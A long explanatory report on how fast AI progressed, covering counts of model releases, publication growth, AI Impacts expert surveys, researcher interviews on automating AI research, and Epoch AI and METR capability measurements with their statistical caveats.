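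Curators also judge which models are important enough to include. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but considered only 156 of them notable. Small models are the most likely to be left out, since a large one usually qualifies on cost alone. A model can also be very influential without reaching the compute threshold. The original Stable Diffusion did the most to spread image generation in 2022, but it is missing from the large-scale counts. Epoch AI reports that even Stable Diffusion 3, released in 2024, used less than 10²³ FLOP, and the original was smaller still.

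The foundation-model counts come from Ecosystem Graphs, a community project that Stanford researchers introduced in 2023. They show four models for 2019 and only two for 2020, but developers are unlikely to have built fewer in 2020, the year GPT-3 was released. The compilers had probably recorded recent models more thoroughly than old ones, so the 75-fold increase from 2020 to 2023 probably overstates the growth. The Stanford AI Index also warns that the project may miss models from China and South Korea.

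Some developers keep their compute secret, which lowers the large-scale counts. Rahman and colleagues confirmed 81 models and listed another 86 that might have passed the threshold but whose developers had not published enough detail. If all 86 qualified, the total would be 167. The team looked for unconfirmed models only from 2022 onwards, so adding them would also make the growth look steeper.

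Secrecy can make growth look like decline. According to Epoch AI, the number of notable models with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021, although the total number of notable models rose by half between 2021 and 2023. Training compute was known for 44 of the 70 base models from 2023. Epoch AI thinks the fall is mostly due to missing data, because developers had become less open and smaller models take time to earn citations.

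When a developer gives no details, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from test scores. For each benchmark, its analysts fit an S-shaped curve relating scores to compute, using models whose compute they know. They use the curve to find the compute that matches the score of the model in question, then take the median across benchmarks. When tested on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, from a Chinese laboratory, was 4.6 times too high. Errors of that size hardly matter for a model far above the threshold, but they can easily misclassify a model close to it.

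Media attention affects which models the curators find. Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new models every week and also follows press releases and online news. It aims to add a release as prominent as GPT-4 within days. Rahman and colleagues found many large models they had never heard of by searching in Chinese on Baidu. When they searched the academic literature, they found none that their other methods had missed.

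After ChatGPT's release, journalists covered AI models that they would have ignored in 2020, so a 2023 model was more likely to be noticed. This probably exaggerates the surge, though it is hard to say by how much. The effect should be small for the largest models, which attracted attention even in 2020, and larger for the many smaller models that make up most of the increase.

### Publications grew more slowly

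The number of AI research papers barely grew in 2022, which suggests that the field as a whole did not suddenly become several times more active. The Stanford AI Index counted about 242,000 AI publications in English and Chinese that year, 1.1% more than in 2021. Over the same period, the number of foundation models rose by 167% and the number of notable models by 17%.

The 1.1% figure needs some care because it covers the year before the count of foundation models reached 149 and because, according to the report, publication data arrives late. In the same report, journal articles grew by 4.5% and conference papers by 30%, so growth varied widely by type of publication. It was also an unusually slow year, given that AI publications nearly tripled between 2010 and 2022, growing by about 9% a year on average.

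Growth in publications remained modest in 2024. Stanford HAI, using a different database that covers only English-language publications, counted about 258,000 that year, 6.3% more than in 2023. Growth in that database has also averaged about 9% a year since 2013. The current count of notable models, by contrast, fell from 119 for 2023 to 98 for 2024.

Releases rose sharply while papers rose only slightly because a company with money and access to chips can build a language model in months from methods that others have published. The number of papers depends mainly on the number of researchers, who take years to train. One would expect this pattern if companies were turning existing research into products, but it doesn't show whether the research itself was getting better.

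### The release rate since 2023

By 2025 a few companies were releasing many of the notable models. OpenAI released 19 of that year's 95, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, according to Stanford HAI. Universities working alone released one, compared with 15 in the first count for 2023.

Less selective counts have kept rising. In November 2026, Epoch AI listed 521 models that used or may have used at least 10²³ FLOP, up from 167 in April 2024. The list grew by an average of about 11 models a month, though some of the additions were older models that Epoch AI had only just found. On Hugging Face, users uploaded about 332,000 models in the last quarter of 2025, more than three times as many as two years earlier. That is roughly 3,600 a day, about as many as Epoch AI has recorded in total.

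## What AI researchers said about the speed of progress

Outsiders could see the surge in releases, but people who worked on AI were better placed to judge whether progress itself was speeding up. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed them in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, repeating most of the questions from a 2016 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between these two surveys. In the second, researchers expected human-level AI much sooner than in the first, but their answers about the speed of progress in their own areas hardly changed.

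### Who answered

All three surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences.

| Survey | Authors contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 1,634, from two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | about 4,271, from the same two | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 18,459, from five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). For the next survey, AI Impacts contacted only a random half of the authors because another group was surveying the rest (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In 2023 the team first ran a trial, offering $50 to one group of 1,003 authors and nothing to another group of the same size (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). More of the group offered money replied,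 so the team extended the offer to everyone.

With response rates this low, the people who replied may differ from those who did not. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so the survey did not mainly attract enthusiasts for the subject. But when Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents in 2023, they found that people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents. This matters for questions about speed because companies were building the leading models, and their staff could see results months before anyone else, as they did with GPT-4.

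### How the team combined the answers

The surveys' main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

As in the 2019 survey, half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and half gave probabilities for fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead). AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The combined forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

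An average curve can describe a view that nobody holds. Suppose nine respondents think HLMI is impossible before 2060 and a tenth is certain that it will exist next year. The average gives it a 10% chance of existing next year. The combined 10% date therefore depends heavily on the most impatient respondents, and the 50% date need not match the median respondent's. (The 2019 survey combined its answers differently and used another definition, so its dates are not directly comparable.)

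### Which half of their careers saw faster progress

All three surveys also asked respondents whether their own area of AI had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it.

| Survey | Second half faster | About the same | First half faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 26% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 23% | 17% |

The middle column is 100% minus the other two. For 2016, Grace and colleagues give these figures in their text but slightly different ones (65%, 24% and 11%) in a table.

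Grace and colleagues conclude that AI progress accelerated over the respondents' research careers, and most respondents in every survey said it had. However, that share fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022, and it rose only to 60% in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out. The share who saw a slowdown was higher in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. If a few hundred people answered each survey, the fall between 2016 and 2022 is probably more than sampling error, but the rise between 2022 and 2023 could easily be chance.

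The share could have fallen even if progress was just as fast, because someone whose area moved quickly the whole time should answer "about the same". In 2016 the median respondent had a six-year career, and so was comparing roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. Deep learning took over much of the field during those years, after AlexNet's success in 2012. By 2022, someone with five years in an area had worked with deep learning throughout. The 2016 figure may be high because so many careers spanned the change to deep learning.

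Careers of different lengths cause a further problem. Suppose an area advances by one unit a year for four years, five units a year for the next two, and three units a year for the last four. Three researchers who have watched it for different lengths of time would each give a different answer.

| Time in the area | Progress in first half | Progress in second half | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
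| 10 years | 9 units | 17 units | Second half faster |
| 6 years | 13 units | 9 units | First half faster |
| 4 years | 6 units | 6 units | About the same |

The survey percentages therefore depend on both what happened in the field and how long respondents have worked in it. Many new researchers joining the field could change the percentages even if everyone reported accurately.

The question also left respondents to choose between measuring progress on a linear or a logarithmic scale. If performance in an area doubles every year for five years, the second half of that period adds 5.7 times as much as the first in absolute terms. Everyone working in that area could therefore honestly answer "second half" in every survey as long as the doubling continued.

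Memory probably biases answers in the same direction. Recent results are easier to recall, and many respondents spent the first half of their time in the field as students who knew less about it. The survey may also miss people whose areas stalled, if they moved on or stopped publishing. These biases were presumably present in 2016 too, so the change between surveys is better evidence than the size of the majority. Asking the same people repeatedly would be better still, and in 2022 AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey for this purpose.

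In a follow-up question, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered during that time. An area that had covered 20% of the distance in five years would need another 20 years at the same rate. In 2023 the median projection calculated this way was 19 years. Grace and colleagues regard this as an overestimate for those areas, because it assumes constant speed and most respondents reported acceleration. It was still fairly close to the combined forecast of 24 years for HLMI.

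### How far the forecasts moved

Some respondents answered a question about the full automation of labor instead of HLMI. They forecast when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
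| Full automation of labor, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which surveyed researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts had originally described the first change as eight years because it compared waiting times, which fell from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. If respondents in 2023 had given the same waiting times as those in 2022, the date would have moved a year later. Instead, the wait fell to 24 years.

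Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. The surveys of 2022 and 2023 shared 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. On average, the date by which a task had a 50% chance of being feasible moved 1.0 year earlier. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 results, and for 15 of them the newer date was later.

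Statistical tests show the same contrast. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who were given probabilities and asked for years, leaving out the most extreme answers. The average date for HLMI moved 12.5 years earlier (95% range 7.6 to 17.4). But only seven of the 32 tasks had a statistically significant change, all towards earlier dates, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

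Researchers brought forward their forecast for when AI could do every task by 13 years, but their forecasts for particular tasks by only one. This is partly because a task that respondents expected in five years cannot move 13 years earlier. The surveys also kept some tasks that AI may already have mastered, and if it had, any future date was too late.

The results look more consistent as proportions. The expected wait fell by about 35% both for HLMI, from 37 years to 24, and for full automation of labor, from 142 years to 93. A 35% cut in an eight-year wait would move a forecast made in 2022 for 2030 to about 2027, or to 2028 if the wait is counted from 2023. Task dates moved somewhat less, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 13 years and one year. Researchers may have come to expect everything to take about two-thirds as long, which changes distant dates most.

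This explanation is incomplete. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when machines could take over four occupations. In the same statistical test, the average date for automating the work of AI researchers moved 22 years earlier, while the date for truck drivers did not change. Respondents had apparently changed their minds much more about research than about driving.

### How the wording changed the answers

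Both framings are ways of asking about the same probability curve, so they should give the same result. In 2023, however, the combined forecast for HLMI was 17 years away (2040) among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, and 34 years away (2057) among people who gave probabilities for fixed years.

The fixed-years framing also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the 2019 survey found a similar effect. In the 2016 data, a regression by Grace and colleagues implies that expected waits were about 29% shorter among people asked for years rather than probabilities. They found no clear guidance in earlier research on which framing is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two groups whose answers differed because of how the question was put.

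Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a much bigger difference. In 2023 the forecast date for full automation of labor was 69 years later than the one for HLMI. Yet HLMI should bring full automation with it, or nearly so, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job that way.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Others may have pictured employers actually replacing workers, although the question was about feasibility.

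These differences are larger than the 13-year shift, so the dates themselves deserve little trust. But the shift could still be real, because a wording that adds 15 years to everyone's answer in both surveys doesn't change the difference between them. Even the framing that produced later dates in 2023 gave a wait of 34 years, which is shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

Changes in who took the survey do not explain the shift either. In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal, but respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave an HLMI date within about three months of the others' date. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest, but even a rise of 20 percentage points in their share of the sample would have moved the combined date by only about two years.

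### Whether the shift shows acceleration

Researchers' forecasts changed between 2022 and 2023, but that change does not directly measure how fast AI progressed. Researchers who had underestimated a steady rate of progress would also bring their forecast dates forward once they noticed their mistake.

The timing suggests that researchers' forecasts depended partly on how much attention AI was getting. The forecast HLMI date moved by only one year in the six years before the 2022 survey, although GPT-3, AlphaFold 2, Codex and PaLM all appeared in that period. It moved by 13 years over the next year, when hundreds of millions of people heard about chatbots and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI. If forecasts closely followed technical progress, more of the change should have come before mid-2022.

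But GPT-4 was a real advance and came out in the same period, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of better models from that of publicity. Researchers may also have needed several years of results before they believed the trend would last.

If respondents had brought forward their HLMI dates because they had seen progress accelerate, one might expect many more of them to report acceleration in their own areas when asked to compare the two halves of their careers. The share who did rose by only four points. This is weak evidence against acceleration, because many respondents worked in areas far from language models, and one extra year is less than half of the second half of a five-year career. But it suggests that the 13-year shift mostly reflected views about the future of AI in general, and perhaps language models in particular, rather than what respondents had seen in their own work.

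Expectations about the pace of progress after HLMI did not change either, even though researchers in 2023 expected HLMI sooner. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years.

### What they thought drove progress, and how fast they wanted it

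Respondents to the surveys also assessed what had made AI progress as fast as it was. They imagined that one input had been scarcer over the previous decade and estimated how much progress would have been lost. AI Impacts reports these median answers for 2022.

| Imagined change | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
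| Half as much work on training data | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much effort by researchers | 25% |

Respondents gave cheaper computing the most credit, but not by much. In the same months, others were arguing over whether chips, money or ideas would run out, and the survey answers gave both sides some support. The low figure for researchers' effort implies that doubling the number of researchers would not come close to doubling the speed of progress. The results are rough, though. In 2023 a surprising number of people answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

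Researchers disagreed on whether faster progress would be good. In 2023 the team asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of the 675 people whose answers AI Impacts reports, 38% preferred faster progress than at the time, 35% slower, and 27% no change. Only 5% wanted it to be much slower.

### What language researchers believed about each other

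People judge the speed of progress partly by what they think their colleagues believe, and they can be wrong about those beliefs. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) conducted a survey in May and June 2022 of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Respondents gave their own opinions and predicted how others would answer.

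Researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling could solve real-world problems. They also overestimated support for benchmarks and underestimated how many thought that linguistic structure and assumptions built into a model's design were important. The field was split almost exactly in half on whether language models understand language.

Michael and colleagues did not ask how fast the field was moving, and only 327 of the 6,323 people in their target population took part. But their result is a reminder that impressions of a field's opinion can be wrong. Someone who judged opinion in mid-2022 by what colleagues seemed to think would have overestimated their confidence in scaling. A loud minority or the attention large models were getting could have created that impression.

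In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 671 respondents rated how far their expectations about the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed from those of a typical researcher in the field. Of these, 44% thought the difference was small, 46% moderate and 10% large.

### Interviews in 2025

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives more of the reasoning behind such views. It reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

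The main subject was whether AI would automate AI research and so speed up its own development. Seventeen of the 25 participants described a gradual path, in which AI systems first become very good at programming and then take on more of the research. One company researcher hoped for tools that would make coding five times faster. Another said a time horizon of 40 hours might be five doublings away. Participants put the level at the time at one or two hours.

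Participants differed more over the obstacles to automated research. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Sixteen of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants named computing power as a possible limit and five named data. Many also thought choosing good research ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out. Still, only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

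A former company researcher attributed the confidence inside the companies to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People there had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Participants at the companies also said that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies have reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Academics said that their culture rewards scepticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a researcher's reputation.

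The interviews don't show who was right, and they are weak evidence of how common each view is, because Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on self-improving AI and recruited others through personal contacts. But if company researchers do perceive faster progress, the AI Impacts surveys probably understate how fast progress seemed to the field as a whole, because people in industry were less likely to answer them.

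That difference in perception could grow. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep to themselves any models that could speed up AI research, and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies did keep these models to themselves, researchers elsewhere would be judging the speed of progress from weaker models than company staff were using.

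## Later measurements of how fast capability rose

Surveys and interviews record how fast progress seemed to researchers. Since 2025, two research groups have also measured old and new models on the same scales. On both scales, the top score rose little in the year after GPT-4 came out, when model releases were surging, then rose much faster from 2024 onwards.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

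Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) compares models released years apart by using the models in between, which have scores on both older and newer benchmarks. These intermediate models are necessary because a 2021 model gets nearly everything wrong on a benchmark written for 2026 and a 2026 model gets nearly everything right on one from 2021, so neither benchmark shows how far apart the two models are.

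Epoch AI assumes that a single number, C, describes how capable a model is. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is how quickly scores rise as models improve. In the simplest case, where guessing earns nothing, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose three models have these scores on two tests:

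| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25% | – |
| Middle model | 75% | 10% |
| New model | – | 50% |

Suppose also that on both tests, ten extra points of capability triple the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. On the easy test, that ratio rises ninefold, from 1:3 for the old model to 3:1 for the middle one, so the middle model is 20 points better. On the hard test, the ratio also rises ninefold, from 1:9 for the middle model to 1:1 for the new one. The new model is therefore 40 points above the old one, although they have no test in common.

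In practice nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities by finding the values that best fit all the known scores. Its 2025 version used around 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### The frontier from Gopher to Claude 3 Opus

The ECI normally leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few benchmark scores. For a study of long-run trends, Epoch AI relaxed its rules and included models from as far back as December 2021. Each model in the table set a record when it came out.

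| Date | Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 104.0 | 82–110 |
| 13 December 2021 | GLaM (Google) | 109.0 | 89–116 |
| 28 January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 110.0 | 94–127 |
| 15 March 2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 118.6 | 104–122 |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 125.8 | 115–133 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 126.6 | 118–131 |

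GPT-3 is missing from the index because Epoch AI had only two usable models from 2019 and 2020 and chose not to go back that far. The index therefore can't show how fast frontier capability rose between GPT-3 and Gopher.

By the central estimates, the frontier gained almost 15 points in the first 97 days, 7 in the next year, and less than 1 in the year after that. Most of the surge in releases came in that last year. Epoch AI's data from September 2026 list 54 models released between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, none of which scored higher than GPT-4. The closest was an updated version of GPT-4, and no listed model from another company came within five points of GPT-4's score.

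The surge raised the level of the models behind the leader. In February 2023 the largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, scored 109.7. In December Mistral AI published the weights of Mixtral 8x7B, which scored 118.0, about the same as GPT-3.5. The best downloadable model had gained eight points in under ten months. The frontier rose by about seven points when GPT-4 came out in March, then did not rise again that year.

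The intervals are wide, especially for the early models. Gopher's true score could plausibly be 110, which would remove much of the jump to GPT-3.5. PaLM scored 114.6, four points below GPT-3.5, which came out three weeks earlier. If these scores are right, PaLM did not raise the frontier in language after all, but the two models' intervals overlap too much to tell.

The evidence for the flat year is stronger. In the September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 (90% interval 121 to 130) and Claude 3 Opus scores 126.5 (122 to 129). The gain would reach eight points, roughly the average yearly rate before 2024, only if GPT-4 were at the bottom of its interval and Claude 3 Opus at the top. It is harder to say which model was better. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored four points below the March version, a much larger difference than the 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

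The first dataset omits two models from late 2023 that could have taken the lead. One is GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. The newer dataset includes it with a score of 126.0, slightly below GPT-4, but dates it to 25 January 2024, when OpenAI released a later preview version. The other is Google's Gemini Ultra, which is missing from both datasets. It scored lower than GPT-4 on MMLU under the same conditions, so it was probably not far ahead, if at all.

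### Measuring models by the length of a task

METR's time horizon measures capability in minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each model tried each task about eight times.

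The team fitted a curve to each model's results:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that β is close to 1, so the odds of success are about h / t. On a four-hour task, the odds would be about one to four, or a 20% chance.

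The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, which models usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

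The human times also come from people who were new to the material. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task in METR's suite is therefore one that would take a new hire two hours, and an experienced employee could finish it much faster.

### Nine seconds, 36 seconds and five minutes

The team first tried the method on longer tasks only, using nine models from 2023 and 2024. The horizon appeared to double every six months across both years, but every three months when the team used only the 2024 models. Models from before 2023 failed every task longer than a minute, so METR staff wrote 66 tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds to extend the record further back.

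By then OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Kwa and colleagues tested replacements that OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the originals' release dates.

| Original | Model tested | Date plotted | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | davinci-002 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 4–15 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 14–59 seconds |
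| GPT-4 | the March 2023 version | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 2.5–9.7 minutes |

This davinci-002 is not the stronger 2022 model of the same name that Google's researchers compared with Minerva. The stand-in for GPT-3.5 came out in September 2023, so plotting it by its own release date puts GPT-3.5 six months after GPT-4.

The rise from 9 seconds to 36 was two doublings in 21.6 months, or nearly 11 months per doubling. The rise from 36 seconds to 5.4 minutes was ninefold, or 3.2 doublings, in 12 months, which is just under four months per doubling. Progress seems to have become almost three times as fast in 2022.

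Three points give only two rates, though, and both depend on the middle one. The apparent slow period followed by a fast one comes entirely from that point, a single stand-in with a low score. If GPT-3.5's horizon was really 59 seconds, the top of its interval, the doubling times become eight months and then five. If it was 14 seconds, they become about 34 months and then less than three. A constant rate also fits fairly well. Doubling every seven months from GPT-3's 9 seconds gives 4.2 minutes for GPT-4, well within its interval, and 77 seconds for GPT-3.5, about twice the measured figure.

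There are two further reasons for doubt. First, the short and long tasks come from different collections, and people's times were recorded differently for each. METR's staff timed themselves on the short tasks, counting only a single step. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the one-minute boundary between the collections, which falls between the horizons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Second, release dates are partly business decisions. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 with the same abilities when it finished training, seven months earlier, the horizon would have doubled about every seven weeks.

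In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks, and the estimate of GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes. The estimate for its November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The first set of tasks had shown some progress between the two versions, but the new set shows almost none, which is consistent with the ECI's flat year. METR did not rerun GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so any doubling time calculated from GPT-3.5 to the new GPT-4 figure mixes two sets of tasks.

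### The acceleration of 2024

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days across all their models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. They suspected that progress had sped up in 2024 but could not easily distinguish the speedup from noise.

Later data strengthened the case. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 record ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025, trying thousands of dates for the join. The best fit put the join at 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

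The date is a little early for the usual explanation, reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's newer data, o1-mini raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6. Two connected lines cannot reproduce a sudden jump, so the best fit starts climbing before it. The dates of some scores may also have contributed. In the first dataset, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 132.3 in May 2024, but in the newer one the May version scores 127.2 and the September version scores 132.7.

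In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a more demanding test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It repeatedly hid the most recent results, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. On three measures (the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but doesn't show its shape.

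The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. In its tasks, a model writes machine-learning code in five attempts with no outside tools. Developers had not been training their models to work this way. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

By September 2026, Epoch AI put the gain at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Much of that difference comes from the flat year at the start of the slower trend, which begins with GPT-4 in March 2023. The highest score among models without reasoning hardly rose until the following spring. It then rose by 10 points in under 11 months, from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Some of the acceleration in 2024 was therefore growth resuming after the flat year, and it began before reasoning models arrived.

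METR's estimates also shortened, though the tasks changed along the way.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days |
| METR, old tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days |
| METR, January 2026 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days |

The newest figure comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They wrote harder tasks because measurements of horizons above 16 hours had become unreliable on the old ones. They found that horizons doubled about every 3.6 months (110 days), which is a tenfold increase each year. This doubling time is longer than 89 days, but the tasks are different, so it is poor evidence of a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, had reported the same tenfold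 rate and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. There was no clear sign of that return by November 2026.

The doubling time seems more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

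### Whether capability has a unit

Some critics reject the question of acceleration. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about the size of an improvement require a scale whose units are all the same size, as degrees Celsius are, and that no such scale exists for AI.

The acceleration in the ECI depends on how the scale is spaced. If every point above 127 counted as half a point, the models would keep their order, and with the benchmark curves redrawn to match, the new scale would predict every score exactly as well as the old one. But the frontier's rise after April 2024 would shrink from 15.5 points a year to about 8, and the acceleration would disappear. Epoch AI prefers its own scale because it gives the benchmark curves a simple, regular shape. That choice is reasonable, but it does not measure how much better one model is than another.

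Time horizons have a real unit, since anyone can check how long a task takes a person, but this answers only part of the objection. METR counts every doubling as equal progress, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. If long tasks are mostly chains of short ones, the later doublings may be easier, because a small gain in reliability at each step lets a model finish a much longer chain. The doubling time could then shrink even if whatever makes the model reliable improved at a steady rate.

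Lewis's objection does not apply to comparisons that use only the ranking of models and the dates they took the lead. GPT-4 led for a long time, whereas today's records are short-lived, so the best model does improve more often now. This does not show how much better each new model is.

### Tests that suit the models

Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if developers train for them, and Epoch AI acknowledges this about the benchmarks in its index. METR's tasks have a different bias because they are tidy, each with clear instructions and an answer that a program can mark.

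Kwa and colleagues checked whether this mattered by scoring the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or having to coordinate with others in real time. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Success rates fell by about eight percentage points for each extra point of messiness, but they rose about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This suggests that the measured horizons are too long for ordinary work, but it doesn't show that their growth is overstated. The evidence also doesn't cover tasks as messy as writing a paper, and it predates most reasoning models.

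The reasoning models make the objection more serious. Developers improve them largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI notes that the three measures on which it found acceleration mostly cover those two fields, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

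METR's November update included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show where models were weak in late 2026, but older models would have to be run on the same tasks to show whether progress on them was slower.

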